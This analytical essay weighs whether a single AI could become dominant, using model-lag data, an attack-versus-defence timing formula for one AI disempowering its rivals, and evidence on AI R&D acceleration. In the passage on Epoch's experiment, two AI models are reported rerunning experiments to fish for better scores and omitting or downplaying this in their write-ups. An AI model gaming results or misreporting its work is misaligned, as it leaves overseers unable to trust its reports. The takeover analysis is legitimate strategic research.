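If both developers wait equally long before release, the delays cancel out and the measured lag is right. But suppose Anthropic had Fable 5.1 working for 90 days before releasing it, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights after 14. The true lag would then be 64 + 90 − 14 = 140 days, more than twice the measured 64. These delays are hypothetical, and outsiders rarely learn the real ones.

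A leader seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to lengthen its delay, so public scores could be least reliable in the situation the single-system forecast describes. Outside inspection has helped only a little so far. From August to October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's progress using benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's account, METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was higher than the company's published one mainly because it included newer unreleased models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

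### Tests that go out of date

Even a fair comparison of public models depends on tests that soon become too easy. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that people design each benchmark to tell the models of the day apart, and developers then improve their models until nearly all of them do well. The gap on the test then closes, though the leading model may still be far better at harder work.

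One analysis divides the history of language models into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, with different tests for each. The early scaling tests were multiple-choice questions, word problems and single-function programming exercises, which would be trivial for today's models. Each era begins when a leading laboratory jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, partly by training on its model's answers, and catch up. Stanford HAI's finding that open-weight models briefly closed the gap in 2024 but fell behind again in 2025 fits this pattern.

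A lag measured shortly after such a jump will therefore look much worse for the follower than one measured a year later, even if followers' ability to copy hasn't changed. Cloutier and colleagues also found that the time open-weight developers took to catch the first closed model halved from each era to the next, though three eras provide only two halvings.

### When access disappears

Being able to use a capable model is different from having one. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy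 under their contracts.

The order didn't change any model's score or release date. Raschka's calculation still includes Fable 5 from 9 June, whether or not a customer in Paris could use it later that month. For such a customer, the frontier became the best model still on offer, while Anthropic and the American government kept the access they had. By the off-switch test for counting systems, all those customers had been relying on one system.

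A firm running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a hedge and negotiate guaranteed access to closed ones. They think open-weight models are more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to political decisions. A government can forbid its hospitals and banks to use these models, and it has no way to make Moonshot or Z.ai publish the next version.

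## Calculating whether a lead is decisive

A 93-day lead would be decisive if the leader could defeat its rivals in 30 days, but it might be worthless if that took two years. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned this comparison into a formula for estimating how likely a single AI is to end up dominant, assuming that at least one AI can plan strategically and seeks power for itself. They hoped for several AIs because they thought that would be safer for people, but the formula doesn't depend on that preference.

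It uses four lengths of time:

- **Takeoff time (TT)** starts when such an AI comes into existence and ends once it is acting on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AI needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
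- **Defence time (DT)** is how long an AI needs, after its takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival whose defence isn't ready.

### Why takeoff time cancels out

Suppose we count days from the start of the first AI's takeoff. The first AI can complete its attack on day TT + AT. The second AI starts its takeoff LT days later, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. The attack succeeds if it comes first:

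TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so we can subtract it:

AT < LT + DT

For example, suppose the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 50 and a defence takes 20. If takeoff lasts 10 days, the attack comes on day 60 and the defence would have been ready on day 90. If takeoff lasts 1,000 days, the attack comes on day 1,050 and the defence would have been ready on day 1,080. In both cases, the attack comes 30 days before the defence would have been ready.

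Bostrom compared takeoff and lag and reached a different conclusion. He also thought the shape of a takeoff mattered. In one of his examples, a project needs nine months to reach a crossover point, after which it advances much faster, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader six months ahead would become strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reached the crossover point. In the formula, the leader's greater strength makes no difference, because every attack succeeds against an unfinished defence and fails against a finished one.

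The formula also favours the attacker. A follower that can defend itself exactly as fast as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later.

### Turning guesses into probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways of working with guesses. One requires only ranking the durations by length. If an attack takes less time than the lag or the defence, it also takes less time than the two combined, so the attacker wins. The ranking leaves the outcome uncertain only if the attack takes longest.

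Their example is somebody who expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. Ignoring ties, the three durations can come in six orders:

| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the attacker win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
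| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact lengths |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact lengths |

The probabilities of the four certain wins add up to 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92. In the remaining 0.08, the attack could succeed or fail. With a 20-day lag and a 15-day defence, for instance, a 30-day attack succeeds but a 40-day attack fails. The probability that one AI wins is therefore at least 0.92.

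Nearly all of that figure comes from the belief that the lag is longer than the attack. The three orders in which this holds account for 0.91 of the 0.92, so anyone who expects attacks to take longer than the lag will get a much lower number.

The other method gives an exact probability but needs more precise guesses. It treats each duration as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread around the mean). In one of their examples, the lag has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, the attack a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, and the defence a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Taking the units as days, the calculation is:

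1. The attacker's margin is LT + DT − AT, and the attack succeeds if this is above zero.
2. The mean margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days.
3. If the durations are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up, even for the duration that we subtract. The total is 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, so the margin's standard deviation is √19, or about 4.36 days.
4. Zero is 12 ÷ 4.36 ≈ 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. A normally distributed quantity gets that high about 0.3% of the time, so the probability that one AI wins is about 0.003.

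The other example has means of 60 days for the lag, 6 for the attack and 3 for the defence. The mean margin is 57 days, with a standard deviation of only 3.3, so the attacker is practically certain to win.

These confident answers depend on very narrow spreads for events that nobody has observed. If all three standard deviations in the first example were three times as large, the attacker's chance would rise from 0.3% to about 18%, even with the same best guesses.

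### The formula with measured lags

The lag in the formula is between two AIs that can each attack or defend on their own, so today's gaps between public models are only stand-ins for it. They still help show how much the result depends on the lag.

By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December. With that lag, a 30-day attack would succeed however quickly the follower could defend itself, because it would finish before the follower reached the level the leader had at the start. A 180-day attack would fail if the defence took less than 87 days (180 − 93).

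The gap between the top two laboratories is shorter. The typical stay at the top of Epoch AI's index is 49 days, which roughly indicates how long a rival needs to catch up. In October 2026 there was no gap, as Epoch AI ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first.

For a cyberattack, the relevant lag is in cyber skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put that lag at six to seven months for the best open-weight model.

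| Lag | 30-day attack | 180-day attack |
|---|---|---|
| At least six months (open-weight models, cyber skills) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 93 days (open-weight models, general index) | Succeeds | Fails if the defence takes under 87 days |
| 49 days (typical time in first place) | Succeeds | Fails if the defence takes under 131 days |
| None (the tie in October 2026) | Fails if the defence takes under 30 days | Fails if the defence takes under 180 days |

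Two people can therefore agree that the lag is 93 days and still disagree about whether one system could win. One thinks it could because they expect attacks to take a month, while the other thinks it couldn't because they expect attacks to take half a year and defences a few weeks. To settle their disagreement, they would need to discuss how long attacks and defences take, since more precise benchmarks wouldn't resolve it.

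A 30-day attack with a 93-day lag succeeds "however quickly" the follower defends itself only because the follower's AI doesn't start on a defence until its own takeoff is over. People could start sooner, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that developers find and repair weaknesses in advance. To stop that 30-day attack, the defence would have to be complete at least 63 days before the follower's AI finished its takeoff, so people and weaker AIs would have to build it.

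Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest limiting the resources that AIs can use. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The follower needs 51 + 50 = 101 days to defend itself, so the attack succeeds by one day. If scarcer resources make both attacks and defences take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days but the follower needs only 51 + 75 = 126, so the attack fails. A lag of the same length helps the leader more when attacks and defences are faster. If better AI halved both times and the lag stayed at 51 days, the attack would take 50 days and the follower would need 76, so the attack would succeed by 26 days.

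### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect defences to take longer than attacks, mainly based on cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance they find the same one. More effort can eventually favour the defender, but the defender has to be very thorough. If the defender repairs 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker finds ten at random, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of those ten is unrepaired.

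AI has greatly increased the effort on both sides. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reported that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

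Maintainers fix software flaws more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger doesn't show yet, but it would take a great many to raise that share much.

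Large, well-staffed firms can do much better. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). There were so many serious disclosures that month that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) noted reports that emergency responders were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working. He expected the rise in discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

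A finished repair also protects nobody until people install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested the open-weight model GLM 5.3 on Firefox. For six versions of the browser, the model produced a working attack after Mozilla's repair became public but before the repair reached users. In the formula's terms, the attack took less time than the rest of the defence, even though the defenders started first.

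This evidence supports the view that AT is often shorter than DT for individual pieces of software, but it doesn't show that the leading AI would win. GLM 5.3 was not the leader, and anybody can download it, so many followers may also be able to attack quickly. Breaking into a browser is also only a small step towards permanently disempowering a rival laboratory or state, which may have offline backups, other data centres and an army, so the whole attack could take much longer.

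### When the leader doesn't know it leads

The simple formula assumes that each AI knows whether it is ahead. In November 2026, that would have been hard to tell even from public models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. But nine days later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked it first on a benchmark of economically valuable work such as chip design, finance and biology, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

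The previous generation was similar. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. An AI planning an attack would also have to guess what unreleased systems its rivals had.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the formula to cover this uncertainty. An AI that is behind can still attack, but its attack comes LT days later than the leader's would, so it succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. Suppose an attack takes 60 days and a defence takes 90, and an AI is sure that the gap is six months but thinks it has only a 50% chance of being ahead. If it is ahead, it wins easily. If it is behind, it would need 60 + 180 = 240 days, and the leader's defence would be ready after 90. Its chance of winning is therefore 50% at best, and the leader might attack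 it first.

Whether a 50% chance of winning justifies an attack depends on what the AI has to lose. Suppose it values winning at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. If its probability of winning is p, attacking is worth 100p, so it should attack only if p is above 60%. If a failed attack is instead worth 50, because nobody would punish it much, attacking is worth 100p + 50(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want failed attacks to leave the attacker much worse off, perhaps because the AIs would lose valuable trade with each other.

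They also suggest giving AIs less information about each other's capabilities, so that none can be confident of winning. This advice is riskier because it relies on their assumption that AIs can't bargain. Rivals that can bargain need to know roughly how strong the other side is before they can agree on terms, so secrecy could discourage a surprise attack but also prevent a deal that would have made one pointless. Goldstein later argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities makes war between AIs and people more likely. Rendall and colleagues have the same worry about governments, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and two governments could each believe they had a good chance of winning and go to war.

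Bargaining may fail even with good information. The leader can still gain by attacking after the follower makes concessions, so the follower has little reason to make them unless something binds the leader to a promise not to attack.

### When one attack doesn't settle everything

The formula assumes a single attack on a single rival, with no uncertainty about the outcome. With several rivals, the leader has to satisfy AT < LT + DT for each of them while dividing its resources between the attacks. If it has an 80% chance of beating each rival and the chances are independent, its chance of beating them all is about 51% with three rivals and about 11% with ten.

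Those figures depend on the rivals having different weaknesses. If all ten run the same model, one successful method might work against all of them, and the leader's chance could return to nearly 80%. Researchers have found that models from different developers also make correlated errors, which could help the leader in the same way.

Layers of defence can also make a single attack less decisive. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses simplified models in which a few more or slightly better layers offset an exponential increase in the number of attackers. For instance, one more independent layer that stops nine attacks in ten offsets a tenfold increase in attackers. But the paper assumes that the attackers are independent. A million copies of one AI that share what they learn might find a way through every layer and then all use it.

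Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think each AI would be more inclined to defend if there were more AIs, because it would face more potential attackers. An experiment with language models suggests the opposite. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as one attacked. Having more than two players raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points compared with the basic game.

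Part of such an increase could come simply from having more players who might attack. If each player independently has a 10% chance of attacking in a round, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two players and 27% with three. The players also had no option to defend, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect to become more attractive. A war doesn't necessarily produce a winner, and adding rivals could make fighting more common while making it harder for anyone to win.

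### Unequal takeoffs

Takeoff time cancels out only if both AIs take equally long. If they don't, the attack succeeds when AT is less than LT + DT plus the follower's takeoff time minus the leader's. Suppose the lag is 93 days, an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 30. With equal takeoff times, the attack is ready 23 days before the defence and succeeds. If the follower shortens its takeoff by 40 days by copying some of the leader's methods, its defence is ready 17 days before the attack.

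A shortage of chips would have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so a Chinese follower might take longer to complete the same steps. Safety work also affects the size of the lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making an AI share human values could make it slightly less capable. Extra caution therefore shrinks the lead if the leader is the more careful developer and widens it if the follower is.

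Takeoff matters even more if the outcome of an attack depends on each side's strength. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that their cancellation would then no longer hold. A follower might finish a defence in time and still lose to an attacker that had already passed Bostrom's crossover point.

### Governments that defend or strike first

The formula covers only AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think it suits a conflict between AI and humanity, because humans don't undergo a takeoff and such a conflict would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. But governments could still affect which AI wins by strengthening defences during the takeoff or destroying the leading project before it was ready to attack.

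*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers this a serious obstacle to an American attempt to win outright. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build highly capable AI. The paper points out that satellites could easily see a large desert compound for such a project, that a rival could attack it, and that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built something that might dominate China or escape control. It proposes a strategy based on the cold war, which combines deterrence with measures to stop dangerous AI from spreading and to contain it.

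To include this threat, the formula needs one more quantity, S, the number of days from the start of the leader's takeoff until a rival government notices the project and disables it. The leader now also needs TT + AT < S. Takeoff time appears on only one side of this inequality, so it no longer cancels out. Suppose S is 200 days and an attack takes 30. If takeoff lasts 60 days, the leader can attack on day 90, before the government acts. If takeoff lasts 300 days, the government disables the project before takeoff ends, even if the nearest rival AI is years behind.

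A slow takeoff therefore makes a single winner less likely if governments are willing and able to strike first, but they might not be. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show how capable the AI inside it is, and a project with copies in several places would be harder to disable. A government would also have to accept the risk of starting a nuclear war.

Patell and Guest say that experts differ greatly on how likely a preventive attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think it most likely. They argue that a rival would be very frightened only if it believed three things: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would see a 12.5% risk to its survival. If the United States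 could persuade the rival that the third had only a 10% chance, the risk would fall to 2.5%, perhaps low enough to prevent an attack.

A promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because an aggressive government could make one, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. The promise would be convincing only if the government stood to lose more by breaking it than it could gain, and the gains might be enormous. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise afterwards, but a decisive advantage could leave them unable to. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible to threaten other countries, rather than just giving the government more to lose. Some of these measures need technology that doesn't exist yet.

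The danger of a first strike also changes the reasons for racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence instead presents governments with a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to let rivals see its AI projects, even though this also makes the projects easier to attack.

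## Judging whether leads will grow or shrink

A follower can stay the same number of months behind a leader for years while the difference in what their AIs can do keeps growing. Whether the difference grows depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open models. In September, its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons to estimate that the best open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months.

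### How a steady lag hides a growing gap

If ability doubles every d months, a leader that is L months ahead is L/d doublings ahead:

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(L/d)

With Mozilla's figures, the leader is 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling ahead, which is a factor of about 1.74 (2^0.8). In the table, the lag stays at 4.4 months and only the doubling time changes.

| Doubling time | Ratio | Follower's longest task when the leader can do 12 hours |
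|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.74 | About 7 hours |
| 4 months | 2.1 | Under 6 hours |
| 2 months | 4.6 | About 2.6 hours |
| 1 month | 21 | 34 minutes |
| 2 weeks | About 760 | About a minute |

All five rows would look the same on a chart of lags, but the gap in hours grows even with a steady doubling time. After two doublings, or 11 months, the leader in the first row could do 48-hour tasks and the follower 28-hour ones, so the gap would have grown from about five hours to about 20.

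These ratios compare task lengths, so a ratio of 760 doesn't mean the leader is 760 times as powerful. Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which each added unit means the same amount of improvement. The formula still shows the direction of change. If progress speeds up and the lag in months doesn't shrink, the follower falls further behind.

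The lag stays constant only if the follower later gets the same acceleration as the leader, like the second of Kokotajlo's two identical cars. If the leader instead doubled its pace while the follower kept to the old one, a follower that started 4.4 months behind would be 8.2 months behind a year later.

### The 11-month extrapolation

Mozilla's separate doubling times, 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, seem to suggest instead that the lead will shrink. Open models gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 of a doubling each month. They are 0.8 of a doubling behind, so at that rate they would catch up in about 11 months, around August 2027.

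There are several reasons not to believe this. If the two trends continued for another 11 months, open models would be 1.74 times ahead of closed ones, but followers advance quickly partly because they can copy a leader, and open models would have no leader left to copy. The date is also very sensitive to small errors. If Mozilla's two doubling times were each wrong by 10% (the upper limit in ErnestScribbler's check of METR's trend), the estimate of 11 months could become more than two years. Mozilla also calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's.

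An earlier extrapolation of this kind has already failed. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in a straight line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on a related index from the same company. Dborin himself had doubted the projection. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The lag on coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other tests had grown moderately.

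Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag was four months, up from about three months in October 2025. The public lag therefore seems to have stayed roughly flat or grown slightly over the past year. By the formula, a flat lag is good news for followers only if the leaders are not accelerating.

### How much AI research AI can do

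Progress seems to be accelerating, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from METR's outside study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it.

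According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main calculation put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times its earlier pace, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The main estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away from the others, but METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

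Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's result to mean that AI alone had sped Anthropic up by 1.7 times, five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AIs. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, one of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. A change that large, driven mainly by one heavily redacted report, suggests the forecast could move a long way again.

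Direct tests of AI as a researcher have gone much worse. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch adjusted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

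Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A laboratory using such agents would need people to check everything the agents reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarizes a July 2026 study in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues set a less defined task. They gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars, then had the papers' authors review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within a day, often because of tests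 on poor data, and they answered criticism by adding caveats. They left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The sample of two papers was very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

But AI already does much of the daily work at these companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol, given a brief prompt, chose training settings, selected chips and ran the final stage of Luna's training. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI independently finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They do much better at checking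 training runs, but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

A laboratory can go twice as fast with agents that can't choose a research direction. If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the whole job takes 50.5% as long, so progress nearly doubles. To go ten times faster, the laboratory would have to automate more than 90% of the work. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a job limits the total speed-up. The failed tests are therefore compatible with METR's result, but they make it less likely that progress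 will soon go from twice as fast to ten times as fast.

Several companies' own assessments are similarly restrained. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The forecasting service FutureSearch notes that Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had not reached the company's research-automation thresholds. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

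In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate, with the lengths that benchmark trends predict. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and he finds that the gap is growing. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so this is a good reason to distrust task lengths as a measure of what AI does in an office. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerns the change in pace and would still hold if every task length were too long by the same factor.

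### Whether software alone could run away

A doubling time of two weeks would require AI that does more than help with coding. In a 2025 paper for the research organization Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined how it might happen. They assumed that AI had taken over all AI research and asked whether better software could then produce runaway progress without additional chips.

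Two forces compete in their model. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easy discoveries come first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. The key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of the software then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

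| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 17 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly past research had improved algorithms and concluded that r could well be above 1. But r could start above 1 and then fall below it as ideas get harder to find.

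Critics mostly attack the assumption that research can continue without more chips, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using data from four laboratories. They found that it can in one version of their model, but that the two have to increase together in the other, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Eth and Davidson had considered both this problem and the months it takes to train a new model, and thought that AI researchers could find ways around them.

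Evidence from the laboratories doesn't settle the argument. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that computing power could become a tighter limit as other obstacles ease. Kirgis and colleagues add that some bottlenecks stay invisible until progress reaches them, as happened with the energy supply for data centres.

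A runaway need not produce a single winner, because several laboratories could go through one at nearly the same time, but small gaps between them would matter far more. A model typically stays first on Epoch AI's index for 49 days. When ability doubles every 5.5 months, a lead of that length gives the leader about 1.2 times the ability of its nearest rival. If ability doubled every two weeks, the same lead would give it about 11 times the ability.

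### Chips, money and unreleased models

If AI does the research, the number of chips a laboratory owns determines how many researchers it has. Today a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips can partly compensate with talented researchers. After full automation, it would have about a tenth as many researchers, of the same quality as the leader's, and a tenth of the capacity for experiments. The unequal distribution of chips would therefore widen leads more than it does now.

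Smuggling reduces the inequality a little. Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips had reached China illegally through Malaysia. That is less than a third of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch also found that China's chip supply is more exposed to disruption than America's.

Revenue pays for chips, and better models bring in more revenue, so a small lead could grow into a large one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Another year at those rates would roughly triple Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. Researchers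 at a rich laboratory can also use AI in ways that a poor one could not afford, and Udinmwen reports that some run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

Followers can cut into that revenue by selling something nearly as good for less. In September, Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index at 30% of the price. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, so these figures are weak evidence about large companies with long contracts.

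A leader can also stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the steady acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that in June 2026, while a government order kept Fable 5 off the market, OpenAI at first gave Sol only to "trusted partners". Edwards and Emberson warn that their four-month estimate of the lag is probably too short because leaders can hold back models.

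A laboratory that withholds a model loses revenue it needs to buy chips. Secrecy therefore makes most sense for a laboratory that already has plenty of money or expects its AI to be worth more as a researcher than as a product. If AI research became fully automated, every leading laboratory might expect this of its AI.

### How followers catch up

Using published methods is the easiest way for a developer to catch up. The human training method in Epoch's experiment was in a public paper, and by the time Epoch finished its report, OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models that had apparently memorized it. However, developers may be publishing fewer of their methods. Anthropic redacted METR's report to avoid helping other developers, so it evidently thinks its unpublished methods would be useful to them.

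Followers can often work out methods that the leader hasn't published. Cloutier and colleagues think that "Nothing stays secret forever", partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Distillation requires access to the better model, so it can't narrow a lead that comes from models nobody outside the leading developer can use. Open-weight models help followers more reliably, because followers can study and modify the whole model, but they only bring followers up to the level of the best open-weight model.

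Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Researchers who had worked on Meta's Llama models left in 2023 to help found Mistral, a French company that released a competitive open-weight model within months. Less knowledge would spread this way if AIs did most of the research, because departing employees couldn't take discoveries that only the AIs understood.

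Theft could close a gap very quickly. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A thief would still need chips to run what it stole, and the copy would fall behind as the leader kept improving. If the leader's ability doubled every two weeks, it would be about four and a half times as capable as a month-old copy.

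All these routes take time, which matters more as progress speeds up. If copying a method takes three months, the leader makes about half a doubling in that time at today's pace. If each doubling took two weeks, the leader would make six and a half, an improvement of about 90 times. AI could also speed up the copying, since it is good at tasks with a clear target, such as matching a rival's known score. But in Epoch's experiment, models that had memorized the human method, or had the paper in front of them, still failed to match its results. For now, carrying out a known method still takes skill, which gives leaders some protection even when their methods leak.

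Through 2026, the forces that spread capability have roughly kept up with those that concentrate it, at least for public models. But people still direct most of the research, and the balance could hold or fail if AI takes over that role.

### What to watch for by the end of 2027

The next year should produce evidence that separates the two forecasts. The thresholds below are rough judgments.

| Measurement | Would favour the single-system forecast | Would favour the distributed forecast |
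|---|---|---|
| Task-length ratio between the best closed and open models | Above 3 | Below 2 |
| Pace inside different laboratories, counting unreleased models | One speeds up far more than the rest | Several speed up by similar amounts |
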